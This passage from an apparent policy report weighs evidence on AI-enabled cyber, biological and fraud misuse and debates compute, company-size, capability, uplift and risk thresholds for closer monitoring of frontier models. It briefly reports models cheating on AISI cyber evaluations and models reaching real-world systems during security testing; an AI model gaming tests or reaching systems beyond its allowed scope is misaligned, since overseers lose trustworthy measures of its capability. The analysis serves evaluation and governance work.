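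AISI then built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber defence agency, reviewed the design. Unlike earlier ranges, Zero Energy had no weak path for models to find, so a model had to discover a way in that the builders had not intended.

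On December 1, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that the two OpenAI models solved Zero Energy in every run they completed. An older OpenAI model never solved it.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

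The median cost fell by about 60% between two models that OpenAI released roughly two months apart. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Constantin adds that the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its ranges before.

The test conditions favoured the models. AISI switched off their cyber safeguards, and no security team was watching the network, whereas a real company might notice an intruder during 15 hours of activity. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that a setup error also gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. With only twelve runs, all successful, the true success rate could be as low as about 78% at the 95% confidence level.

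These conditions weaken predictions about real companies more than they weaken the comparison between models, because GPT-5.6 Sol also ran without safeguards on the same range and failed every time.

AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) cautions that its results do not reflect public use, where safeguards are on. But the results without safeguards are arguably the right ones for the argument about monitoring, because providers store activity partly in case their classifiers and refusals fail, and the test gives an idea of what capabilities an attacker would then have.

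Other tests show the same pattern. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, compared GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on finding unknown flaws in real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that success rose from 14% for Sol to 63% for Astra on easy challenges, and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category, Elite. On a separate set of complete simulated attacks, the average success rate rose from 27% to 59%. The difficulty labels are rough, since Sol did slightly better on the hard challenges than on the easy ones, but Astra did better than Sol at every level except Elite.

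Scores like these can be too high or too low. AISI found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, which could inflate their scores. It also found that the usual limits on computing power affect how capable a model appears, so a test with a low limit may understate what a patient attacker could achieve. Neither problem seems large enough to explain a change from no successes to success in every completed run.

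AI cyber capability was growing quickly even before the Astra models. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks leading models could complete with 80% reliability was doubling every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. In November 2025, AISI had estimated a doubling time of eight months.

### Finding flaws and exploiting them

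A model can improve at one part of an attack much more than at another. An attacker has to find a weakness in software and then build an exploit, which uses the weakness to do something the software should not allow. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence on Mythos Preview and reached different conclusions about its ability to find weaknesses and its ability to build exploits.

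The improvement was clear for exploits. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combined about fifteen cybersecurity tests into one index and compared each model's score with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of three to 13 months. Even the low end is a noticeable jump. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead.

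Models' ability to find flaws was harder to measure because they had no room left to improve on any suitable test. Epoch AI instead counted the serious flaws that 21 notable organisations recorded. The count exceeded its 2025 average by 142% in April and 262% in May, just after Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Mythos Preview. But Anthropic had also committed up to $100 million in credits to help them search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding.

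The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited data-transfer tool, had reportedly already used several AI scanners on it. Mythos Preview then found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. AISLE, a startup, claims that even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic presented to showcase Mythos Preview. Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's advantage probably lay more in raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws were serious.

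Greater capability therefore seems to add more danger in building exploits than in finding flaws. This fits Anthropic's looser rule for finding flaws with Fable 5.1 and suggests that a single tier for "cybersecurity" may be too coarse. A customer who only searches for flaws might gain little dangerous ability from the stronger model but would still face the same 30 days of storage.

### Whether models help novices with biology

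Tests of a model working alone leave out the person using it. This matters most in biology, where someone still has to do the laboratory work. Researchers can measure uplift directly by giving one group of people a model and comparing them with a group that has only ordinary resources.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes the largest and longest randomised trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. The trial assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models from mid-2025. Of those with models, 5.2% completed the full set of core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without.

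That is roughly four people against five, so the trial found no sign that models helped novices finish. With so few finishers, it could have detected only a very large effect on completion. Exploratory analyses did suggest that the models helped people start tasks and get further through the procedures. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any individual AI model, perhaps because video conveys manual skills better than text.

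Results were very different for work that people can do at a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) recruited ten people from fields such as English and philosophy, who answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months. Another 47 people with scientific backgrounds and programming skills worked on longer coding tasks, usually one each. Novices with models were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet. Ten people is a small group even if each answers many questions, but the effect is large.

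The trials suggest that models from that period greatly improved novices' ability to work things out but helped them much less with making anything. Someone planning harm would need to do both. A model's high score on a biology exam is therefore weaker evidence than commonly assumed that its users are dangerous, at least when they have no laboratory training.

The laboratory trial used models from mid-2025, before Mythos Preview, Fable 5 or Astra existed, so it does not settle whether the danger grows as models improve. Researchers would have to repeat it with newer models to see whether the difference between the groups changes. A model that can analyze video of someone's work and correct mistakes might supply some of the practical guidance that text could not.

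The trials also studied only novices. A trained virologist already has the manual skills that the novices lacked, so better ideas or faster analysis might help her more. Anthropic widened Fable 5's biology classifiers partly with such users in mind. Public trials with experts are harder to run, because a realistic one could itself produce dangerous knowledge.

### Misuse that providers have stopped

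Those behind the operations in Anthropic's September 2026 threat report included suspected state spies, criminals, spyware sellers and propaganda institutions. Anthropic found that nearly all of them had used its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. The only case involving a Fable or Mythos-class model was one of illicit distillation, which means copying a model through its answers.

This is weaker evidence against watching the top tier more closely than it first appears. Because of the June suspension, the public could use Fable 5 for little more than two of the nine months the report covers, and only vetted users had Mythos. Anthropic also says its safeguards greatly reduce these models' ability to perform harmful cyber tasks.

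Opus was itself a strong alternative, since an Opus model was the most capable that Anthropic sold to the public until June. The cases show that people could do serious harm with models below the top tier, but not that an old or cheap model would have been enough.

One operation probably did depend on fairly capable models. A group that Anthropic linked to Russian state espionage automated much of its work, from preparing deceptive emails to extracting stolen files. Human operators stepped in mainly to refine the automated procedures. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government authority in North Africa.

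Criminals have adopted similar methods. Anthropic disrupted several suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment to keep it private. One affiliate broke into a software company and used that access to take data belonging to about 200 of its customers. AI agents did nearly all the work. Anthropic's investigators no longer treat the sophistication of an attack as a reliable sign of who is behind it, because individuals now run campaigns that would have required many skilled people a year earlier.

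In another intrusion, an attacker stole a key that connected a company's software to an AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. This closely resembles the hypothetical theft at Larkfield. A 30-day record of activity could have captured the whole episode. The case supports keeping such records, but not necessarily only for the strongest models.

An analysis of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for breaking its cyber rules between March 2025 and March 2026 also suggests that the danger depends on more than a model's capability. Orchestration, meaning how well a user organised AI agents and tools to work together, separated high-risk users from low-risk ones, while technical skill no longer did. Better models can make orchestration easier, but two people using the same model may still differ greatly in what they can do with it.

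Fraud depends much less on a top-tier model. In August 2025 Anthropic described a romance-scam bot, a shop selling stolen card details and services that created false identities, all using models that are now more than a year old. The 2026 cases include a network of fake dating apps. A scammer needs believable text that costs little to produce in bulk, and models could write it long before they could break into a well-defended network.

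Covert political campaigns are similar. Older models can already write a convincing false comment or article, and the propagandist's remaining difficulty is getting people to read and believe it. A better model may improve the writing or help manage more accounts, but it can't guarantee an audience. It therefore makes sense that OpenAI prefers to address influence operations by monitoring use after release rather than testing capabilities beforehand.

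The table sorts the main cases by how much they seem to have depended on a strong model. The last column is a judgement based on the published accounts, because nobody reran the operations with weaker models.

| Case | Models used | Did it need a top-tier model? |
|---|---|---|
| Romance scams, stolen cards and false identities (2025) | Models available by August 2025 | No |
| Fake dating apps | Haiku, Sonnet or Opus | Probably not |
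| Russian espionage | Haiku, Sonnet or Opus | Not a Covered Model, but probably a capable one |
| ShinyHunters data theft | Haiku, Sonnet or Opus | Not a Covered Model, but probably a capable one |
| Illicit distillation | A Fable or Mythos-class model | Yes, because the model itself was the target |
| Tumbler Ridge | ChatGPT | No |

Nothing in the published account of the Tumbler Ridge shooting suggests that a better model would have made the attack worse or that a weaker one would have prevented it. People disagree about whether OpenAI should have called the police, which is a question about duties to report.

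More storage might not have helped either, because OpenAI's staff had already read the posts and banned the user. A rule that reserved close review for the most capable models could have made such a case easier to miss, because a person can describe a shooting to any chatbot.

### Attacks that victims report

Reports from victims provide a partial check on what providers publish. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that, as of September 22, 2026, software makers were issuing fixes at a record rate but nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks. Two months later, the NCSC announced that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September.

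Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the NCSC blamed widely available hacking frameworks combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal resellers of access to commercial ones. It did not attribute the rise to the most capable models. The attackers exploited familiar kinds of weakness, but they worked faster, searched more thoroughly and spent less. The NCSC thought ordinary good security practice could have prevented nearly everything it had seen.

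The strongest models may not need unusual methods against poorly defended targets either. During security evaluations over the summer, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real-world systems, in most cases by basic means such as reusing exposed login details. A strong model or a merely good one could put a small firm with an old password on the internet at risk, so the difference between them probably matters most when the target is well defended, as Zero Energy was.

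Open models are also narrowing the gap with closed ones. AISI found that two open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on hacking tasks as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. The lag had been six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI warned that the shorter lag does not predict whether open models will match the more recent jumps in performance by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

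If they do, an ability that appears only in a closely monitored model one spring could be available without any monitoring by the following winter. Monitoring the top tier would still give companies time to fix their systems. But the danger from a given level of capability would keep growing after that level stopped being exceptional, as more people gained access and the cost fell.

Defenders benefit from stronger models too. In early November the head of the NCSC noted that the Linux kernel project, which maintains the core of a widely used operating system, had fixed more than a thousand flaws in a month. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that he nevertheless expected many more incidents in the coming months. One of his senior colleagues thought AI would favour attackers for now, because defenders could not yet rely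 on automated systems to respond on their own. The net danger depends on both what the models can do and how quickly organisations install the fixes.

### What published cases leave out

Providers can publish only the misuse they detect. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, the company finds suspicious activity through its detection tools, its enforcement team, intelligence partners and open sources. Anthropic publishes only some of the cases it finds, and it describes those in its September report as the most notable and novel ones, not typical misuse.

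These two filters probably bias the evidence in opposite directions. Choosing novel cases makes misuse look more sophisticated than it usually is, since a company has little reason to write about another ordinary scam. Imperfect detection may make misuse look less sophisticated, because the most careful attackers are the hardest to find.

The same misuse could therefore produce quite different reports. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are 100 serious cases a year on a provider's weaker models and 20 on its strongest. If the provider monitors the strongest models more closely, and so detects 80% of cases there but 20% on the weaker models, it finds 16 cases on the strongest and 20 on the weaker, and the strongest look almost as heavily misused. If the people misusing the strongest models are skilled enough that the provider detects only 10% of their cases, it finds 2 on the strongest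 and 20 on the weaker, and the strongest look safe.

Anthropic's finding of almost no misuse of Fable and Mythos is open to the same doubt. The safeguards may have worked, attackers may have preferred models they already knew, or the company may not have found the misuse yet. The report cannot distinguish between these explanations. A later report covering a full year of general availability would be more informative, particularly if Anthropic also published how much each model was used.

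Victims' reports depend less on providers, but they have a similar weakness. The NCSC notes that current frameworks are noisy and therefore easy to detect, and that future ones may not be. Victims presumably report noisy attacks more often, and those may also be the ones that use cheaper models.

Case counts also don't measure how severe each case was. The argument for proportionate monitoring depends on how much damage one malicious user can do, and a single break-in at a power company could do more damage than thousands of romance scams. Anthropic tries to assess uplift from the speed, scale and depth of an operation. That is a sensible start, but it requires estimating what the same people would have achieved without the model.

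### Which harms follow capability

Attacks on well-defended networks have the strongest link to capability. The newest models succeed where a recent one failed, at a cost many criminals could afford, and several independent tests show the improvement. The record of misuse contains no confirmed case of such an attack using a Covered Model, but these models have been on sale too briefly for that to be reassuring.

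For attacks on poorly defended organisations, capability matters up to a point. A model has to be good enough to carry out many steps without constant help, and the rise in these attacks since September suggests that cheap models have reached that level. Beyond that level, further gains in skill probably matter less than price, availability and how well the attacker organises the work. Closer monitoring of only the newest models would therefore miss much of this misuse.

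The answer is least certain for biological misuse. Models clearly help novices with knowledge and analysis, but the best laboratory trial found no increase in the number who finished. The evidence on novices is old by the field's standards, and there is almost no evidence on experts. A provider might still reasonably monitor its strongest models more closely for biological misuse, because waiting for a confirmed case could be disastrous, but it would be acting more on caution than on demonstrated harm.

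The danger from fraud, influence campaigns and threats of violence increases little, if at all, as models improve. Older models can write the messages, and the harm depends more on the number of victims, the size of the audience or one person's intentions. A provider that wants to catch such misuse has to monitor its ordinary models too, including the free chatbot most people use.

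## Where the thresholds should lie

Stronger models make some misuse more dangerous, especially attacks on well-defended networks. A provider that wants to monitor stronger models more closely must decide which ones qualify. The threshold could be based on training compute, a test result, measured uplift, an estimate of risk, or the size of the developer. The measures that are easiest to check tend to track harm least closely, which is why much of the debate is about how to combine different measures.

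### Training compute in three laws

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculate that one Nvidia A100, a chip made for AI data centres, can perform about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week at its rated speed. Ten thousand of them would need about five weeks to reach 10²⁵ operations and a year to reach 10²⁶, both figures that current law uses.

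| Law | Compute figure | Training that counts | Size test |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ operations | Work to improve the model before release, including synthetic data and fine-tuning | None |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ | The original run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes | Over $500 million in revenue the previous year, for the heavier duties |
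| New York's RAISE Act | More than 10²⁶ | The original run and later training or fine-tuning | Same as California |

In the EU, a model above the threshold is presumed to match or exceed the most advanced models, and therefore to pose "systemic risk", though its provider can argue otherwise. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, based on criteria such as the quality of its training data and its number of users. The threshold has mattered more since August 2, 2026, when the Commission gained the power to fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

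California's law, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, has no such presumption and defines a general-purpose model above 10²⁶ operations as a "frontier model". The law firm Davis Polk says New York's compute figure is the same, and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* gives the New York law's start date as January 1, 2027.

### Why the compute line drifts

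A fixed compute threshold covers more models every year. Heim and Koessler estimate that training compute has grown about fourfold a year since 2010. At that rate, a developer whose largest training run is a tenth of the legal threshold will reach it in about 20 months. In July 2024, only one model on the EU market had officially crossed 10²⁵ operations, though outside estimates put a few others, including GPT-4, above that level.

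A year later, in a statement published with the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the independent experts who led the drafting of the EU's code of practice on these risks warned that hundreds of models could exceed the figure within a few years. They said they had written the code for about 5 to 15 providers. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted a higher figure to spare their own companies. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that in April 2026 the Commission had still not committed to a change, although tens of models were expected to exceed the figure within months.

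The same figure also misses capable models, because developers and users can improve a model without a much larger training run. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which reasons through a problem before answering and does better when it has more time. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) points out that a smaller version, o1-mini, beat many leading models at mathematics and coding, although its training almost certainly used fewer than 10²⁶ operations.

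Later examples are more extreme. Goemans and colleagues describe a small open model, Qwen3-4B, that matched larger reasoning models such as o3-mini by using extra computing power on each answer in a new way. They also cite research in which specialised data improved performance as much as a thousandfold increase in training compute would have. A government agency or company with such data could make a model well below the legal threshold much stronger.

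These two faults call for opposite corrections. Raising the figure would exempt ordinary models from the rules but miss more small, efficient ones, while lowering it would catch those but also cover start-ups and university groups. Heim and Koessler add that the right figure also depends on society's defences, since better ones could make a given level of capability less dangerous.

People can also disagree about how to count the computing used to train a model. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the total should include computing used to generate training data or to restart a failed run. The EU's guidance counts computing used to generate data, while California's definition doesn't mention it, so the same model could have a different total under each. A company near the threshold would have a reason to prefer the smaller total.

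### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler accept that compute is only a crude proxy for risk, but defend it as an inexpensive first filter for picking out models that deserve a closer look. A developer can estimate a model's training compute before training begins, and a cloud company can verify it without learning trade secrets. A compute threshold is also hard to evade, because a developer who cuts training compute usually gets a weaker model. And because compute is expensive, a high threshold spares small companies.

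Their argument depends on matching the burden of a duty to the precision of the measure that triggers it. A crude measure should trigger only light or reversible duties, such as notifying a regulator and testing the model. Capability tests, which are slower but more precise, should then determine which safeguards are required. If the tests show that a model is harmless, its developer should be able to drop any precautions it has already taken.

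On this reasoning, 10²⁶ operations might be enough to require a provider to test a model for hacking ability, but whether it must also store every customer's conversations for 30 days would depend on the test result.

Events since 2024 have weakened parts of the case. Heim and Koessler recommended counting only the compute used in the main training run, because later stages usually added about 1% to the total, and about 14% in the largest example they knew of for a general model. A year later, Ball and Ramakrishnan reported industry estimates that these stages made up 10 to 20% of the total, and many observers expected the share to rise. California and New York count these later stages. Heim and Koessler also doubted that later improvements would let a model advance by several generations, but that doubt looks less justified after o1-mini.

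It is acceptable for a filter to catch some harmless models, since testing will clear them, but a dangerous model that it misses may never be tested. To catch some of these models, the original New York law covered smaller models trained on the output of a frontier model if the computing cost more than $5 million, according to Mondaq. Another way is to look at the company, since the developer of a small but powerful model has often built very large ones too.

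### The size of the developer

Ball and Ramakrishnan would apply the rules to any company that spends more than a set amount each year on AI research or computing, whatever technique it uses to improve its models. The rules could also address dangers that no single model creates, such as an employee who sabotages safety systems. US financial regulation often applies to firms in this way, because financial products change faster than the firms that sell them.

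California and New York use a developer's size as a second test after compute. New York at first defined a large developer as one that had spent more than $100 million in total on computing. An amendment replaced this with California's threshold of $500 million in revenue, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Revenue is easy to audit but an odd measure of danger. A new laboratory with billions of dollars from investors and nothing yet on sale would fall below the revenue threshold, though Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending test would cover it.

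Any threshold based on company size can miss a small company with a dangerous model. California's legislators acknowledged in the law that smaller developers may one day pose catastrophic risks and that further legislation may then be necessary.

For monitoring, the bigger drawback is that a company-size test treats all of a company's models the same. OpenAI is equally large whether a customer uses Astra or an old chatbot. A size test can determine which companies must have capability tiers, but assigning models to those tiers requires another criterion.

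The number of users may be a better threshold for fraud and covert political campaigns, where the harm depends mainly on scale. Heim and Koessler suggest combining compute with user numbers to cover the most widely used models. The EU already imposes extra duties on social media platforms and search engines once they reach 45 million monthly users. An AI provider could likewise start by reviewing patterns of fraud on its most popular model, even if that model were far from its strongest.

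### Test results and saturated tests

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer must add safeguards. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, recommend that companies rely mainly on capability thresholds for now, because capability is more closely linked to harm than compute is and easier to assess than risk. OpenAI's High and Critical levels and Google DeepMind's Critical Capability Levels are examples.

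Evidence of what a model can do comes from standard tests, called benchmarks, and from experts who probe the model more freely. Testers can show that a model has an ability but can't easily show that it lacks one, because a slight rewording of a question can change the result, and a tester with more money or better tools may succeed where another failed. Goemans and colleagues note that developers increasingly ask what a person with given resources could get from a model in a given time. For example, a threshold might be that three people with $10,000 of computing could use the model to break into a hardened network within a month. That is easier to check than "advanced cyber capability".

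Benchmarks also become saturated, which means the best models score so close to the maximum that the test can no longer distinguish between them. Suppose a provider puts any model that scores 80% on a hacking test into its high tier. If every new model scores 99% two years later, the provider can't use the test to tell which of them belongs in a still higher tier. The provider then needs a harder test, which may take months to build, as the Zero Energy range did.

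A saturated test still has some use. If the original 80% threshold marked a real danger, every later model that passes it is still dangerous, even if passing has become common. The provider should move the threshold only if the danger has changed, for instance because companies have fixed the weaknesses that such models exploit.

Companies' thresholds are often too vague for an outsider to apply. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' policies against 65 criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and many thresholds used words such as "severe" without a measurable condition. The scores are based on written commitments, so a company may do more in practice than its policy promises.

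### Designation by judgement

Anthropic designates Covered Models by judgement rather than by a set test score. This avoids the problem of saturated tests and lets the company respond to an ability that nobody had thought to test for. It also means that no model is left out only because it scored just below a cutoff.

The drawback is that nobody else can predict or check the decision. Outsiders can see that Opus 5.5 is not a Covered Model, but the policy doesn't specify how much stronger it would have to be to become one. Larkfield, the hypothetical hospital software firm, can't know whether the next model it wants will require new contracts with its hospitals.

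Another reason to fix a limit in advance, according to Koessler and colleagues, is that companies have strong incentives to decide afterwards that the risk they found is acceptable. There is no obvious sign that Anthropic has done this, since its designations so far have lost it customers' goodwill. The temptation would be stronger if a competitor released an equally capable model with no storage rule.

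The EU's law also allows for judgement, since the Commission can designate a model below the compute threshold, but the Commission must consider a published list of criteria. A company could do something similar by publishing the main test results and its reasons for each decision, including for models it nearly designated. The company would keep its discretion, and customers would gradually learn where the threshold was.

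### Measured uplift

An uplift threshold, like those in OpenAI's biological tiers, depends on how much more people can do with a model than without it. Koessler and colleagues also favour measuring the increase in harm where AI worsens an existing danger. They want it measured in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

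The baseline is hard to choose, because comparing a model with competitors' models can excuse weak safeguards on all of them. Koessler and colleagues see the same danger in counting models that competitors have yet to release. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure risk relative to competitors. California's law is stricter. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that is available in a similar form elsewhere, but only if the source is "other than a foundation model", so a developer cannot use a competitor's careless release as an excuse.

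Measuring uplift is also slow and expensive. If a model doubled the 6.6% completion rate that novices without AI achieved in the laboratory trial, a new trial would need about 640 people to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. By the time researchers had recruited them and analysed the results, the model would probably be out of date. Uplift trials are therefore better for checking whether a capability threshold is in the right place than for assigning a new model to a tier.

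### Estimated risk

Risk combines the likelihood of harm with its severity, and a risk threshold is the most risk a company or regulator will accept. Other industries have used such thresholds for decades. Under US aviation guidance, a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should have a probability of at most one in a billion per flight hour. A British nuclear plant may not expose a member of the public to a yearly risk of death above one in 10,000.

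Koessler and colleagues make several arguments for risk thresholds in AI. A risk threshold is based on the harm itself, so a harmless ability can't trigger it. It can also measure the risks from biology and hacking on the same scale, so that a company does not spend heavily on the smaller one. Finally, it lets developers find cheaper safeguards, as long as the remaining risk is low enough.

Koessler and colleagues also take seriously the objections that there is little data on past disasters involving AI and that companies and governments each hold only part of the information. A company knows its model, while intelligence agencies know more about who might misuse it. A company that wants to release a model also has an incentive to estimate the risk as low. The researchers suggest bringing in outside assessors, or asking different people to estimate separate steps of an attack so that no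 one person controls the result.

Estimates of the risk a new model adds depend heavily on how many people attempt an attack, and nobody knows that number to within a factor of ten. Suppose, using invented numbers, that society will accept an extra one-in-a-million chance per year of an attack that kills 1,000 people. If 100 people a year seriously attempt one, and the model raises each person's chance of success by one in 50 million, the added risk is two in a million, twice the limit. Monitoring that stopped half the attempts would bring it down to the limit. If only 10 people attempt it, the model is well within the limit with no extra monitoring, and if 1,000 do, it exceeds the limit twentyfold.

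The acceptable level of risk is just as uncertain. Koessler and colleagues found that limits on the annual probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion across different industries and countries.

They therefore recommend using risk thresholds indirectly. A company would state how much risk it accepts, trace how a model could lead to harm, and use this to work out the capability level at which the risk would be too high. It would then decide individual cases by testing the model's capabilities. Schuett, Williams and colleagues, in *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, gave the US standards institute NIST similar advice, urging it not to let companies base release decisions on risk estimates alone.

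The law has since moved partly towards this. The EU's code asks companies to define and justify tiers of risk, and California requires large developers to describe how they set thresholds for catastrophic risk, but both let the company choose the level. The low scores from Stelling and colleagues suggest that few companies have taken the first step of stating how much risk they accept.

Many regulators of older industries set two limits on risk, an approach that suits monitoring well. An activity may not go ahead if its risk is above the higher limit. Between the two limits, the operator must keep reducing the risk until further measures would cost grossly more than they were worth. An AI provider could similarly add more monitoring in the middle range as long as the benefit justified the loss of privacy. This would avoid a sudden jump from no storage to 30 days of storage, although people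 could still disagree about what counts as "grossly" more.

### Separate lines for hacking and biology

A model can improve at hacking much faster than at biology, so one threshold for general capability will be too strict for some uses or too loose for others. The US executive order of 2023 set a separate threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, a thousandth of the general threshold. The White House rescinded the order in January 2025.

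Heim and Koessler were unsure that the threshold for biological models made sense. Specialised tools, such as those that predict protein shapes, need about a hundredth of the computing that general models do, so a low threshold would cover many laboratories. Data quality also matters more for these tools, and there was little evidence that extra computing reliably made them more capable.

For general models, separate test-based thresholds for hacking and biology seem more promising. Evidence on hacking arrives faster, because a tester can run a model against a simulated network many times in a week, while testing in biology depends on slow trials with people. A provider might therefore wait for a clear result on hacking but act on weaker evidence in biology.

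The risks allowed under separate thresholds have to add up to a total that people accept. Koessler and colleagues give the example of US rocket launches, for which regulators once allowed a risk of 30 in a million each from debris, toxic release and blast. They later replaced these limits with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three, close to the earlier total of 90. If an AI company sets separate limits for hacking, biology and fraud, the total risk can be large even if each limit looks modest.

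A provider would also have to decide which conversations to store when a model crosses the threshold in only one field. It could store all of them, as Anthropic does for Covered Models, or only those in the dangerous field. The narrower rule would spare most users, but it depends on a classifier that can recognise the field, and a long hacking campaign may consist mostly of ordinary programming. This is a reason to store more widely for hacking than for biology, where the sensitive questions are probably easier to recognise.

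### Safety margins

A safety margin puts the threshold below the level at which a model is expected to become dangerous, to allow for errors in testing and improvements made afterwards. Heim and Koessler suggest lowering a compute threshold about tenfold to cover future techniques that improve finished models. They cite estimates that existing techniques can improve a model as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would. If future techniques are as powerful, a tenfold margin might not be enough.

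A margin also gives providers time to prepare. Anthropic took more than five months to revise its storage rule into a version that many large customers could accept. If a provider starts building its monitoring only when a model is dangerous, the model may be on sale for months without it. Schuett and colleagues therefore want developers to assess how close each model is to a threshold, not just whether it has crossed. The EU's code similarly calls for estimates of when a company expects to reach its next tier of risk.

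The right size for the margin depends on how much harm each mistake would do. With a wide margin, a provider stores the conversations of many people who use a model that turns out to be harmless, while with a narrow one it may miss serious misuse. Extra storage is easier to reverse than a successful attack, which favours a fairly wide margin. This holds only if the provider deletes the data and lowers the tier when tests find no cause for concern, since a temporary precaution could otherwise easily become permanent.

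### How often to revise the line

DNA synthesis screening shows the value of a clear threshold and the need to change it. Under the 2024 US framework, the screening window was to shrink from 200 nucleotides to 50. An auditor can easily check such a rule because everyone counts nucleotides the same way. The government also published the new length in advance, which gave suppliers about two years to improve their software.

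Sequence length is only a proxy for danger, and so is training compute. Compute also has a further limitation. Fifty nucleotides are the same length in 2026 as in 2024, but a given number of operations now trains a more capable model. A compute threshold would therefore need regular revision even if views on which models are dangerous stayed the same.

Politics can also disrupt a planned revision. The Center for Health Security records that a presidential order of May 2025 called for a revised or replacement framework within 90 days. The replacement arrived in November 2026, about 15 months late.

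AI moves faster than that. In November 2026 METR reported that the length of tasks AI models can complete, largely software-based ones, was doubling about every 3.6 months. METR measures a task's length by how long a skilled person would need, and counts the task as within reach if a model succeeds half the time. Public models could manage tasks of up to 27 hours. The table shows what would happen between reviews if the trend continued, and if it slowed to half the speed.

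| Time between reviews | Growth at METR's rate | Growth at half that speed | A 27-hour task becomes, at METR's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.8-fold | 1.3-fold | 48 hours |
| 6 months | 3-fold | 1.8-fold | 86 hours, about two working weeks |
| 1 year | 10-fold | 3-fold | 270 hours, about seven working weeks |
| 2 years | 100-fold | 10-fold | 2,700 hours, more than a working year |
| 4 years | 10,000-fold | 100-fold | 280,000 hours, about 140 working years |

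The last row is a good reason not to trust the trend for that long. Nobody knows how to test a model on a task that would take one person 140 years. The shorter intervals are more useful. A provider that needs six months to introduce closer monitoring would have to start when models can complete tasks about a third as long as the ones it is worried about. During a 15-month delay, like the one in DNA screening, the length of the tasks models can complete would grow 18-fold.

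Task length does not measure danger. A 27-hour task might be moving a hospital's records to a new database, while a much shorter one might be breaking into a computer system. The danger also depends on a model's safeguards, who can use it and how well potential targets defend themselves. A 10-fold increase in task length is a reason to check whether a threshold still makes sense, but not to move it by the same amount, because the increase does not make misuse 10 times worse.

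Existing review periods look long by this standard. California's technology department must recommend to the legislature every year, starting by January 1, 2027, whether to update the law's definitions, but it cannot change them itself. An earlier version of the bill let the Attorney General adjust a definition by regulation, but the California State Assembly notes that this power was removed to address opponents' concerns. The experts behind the EU's code suggested reviewing it about every two years, with emergency changes in rare cases. Heim and Koessler wanted compute thresholds checked at least every couple of months.

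Frequent changes also make it hard for companies to plan. Heim and Koessler mention a threshold that adjusts automatically, for instance by staying at a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far. This would keep the number of covered models small, but a model would leave the high tier once much larger ones appeared, even if it could still do as much damage as before. Such a threshold would therefore suit a law meant to cover the most advanced models better than a rule meant to catch misuse.

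Regulators and providers could instead tie reviews to progress, re-examining a threshold whenever a new model completes tasks three times as long as the strongest model could at the last review, or whenever a leading test becomes saturated. At the rate of progress METR currently measures, the first condition would be met about every six months. If progress slowed by half, it would be met about once a year, without anyone having to rewrite the schedule.

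## What screening and monitoring miss

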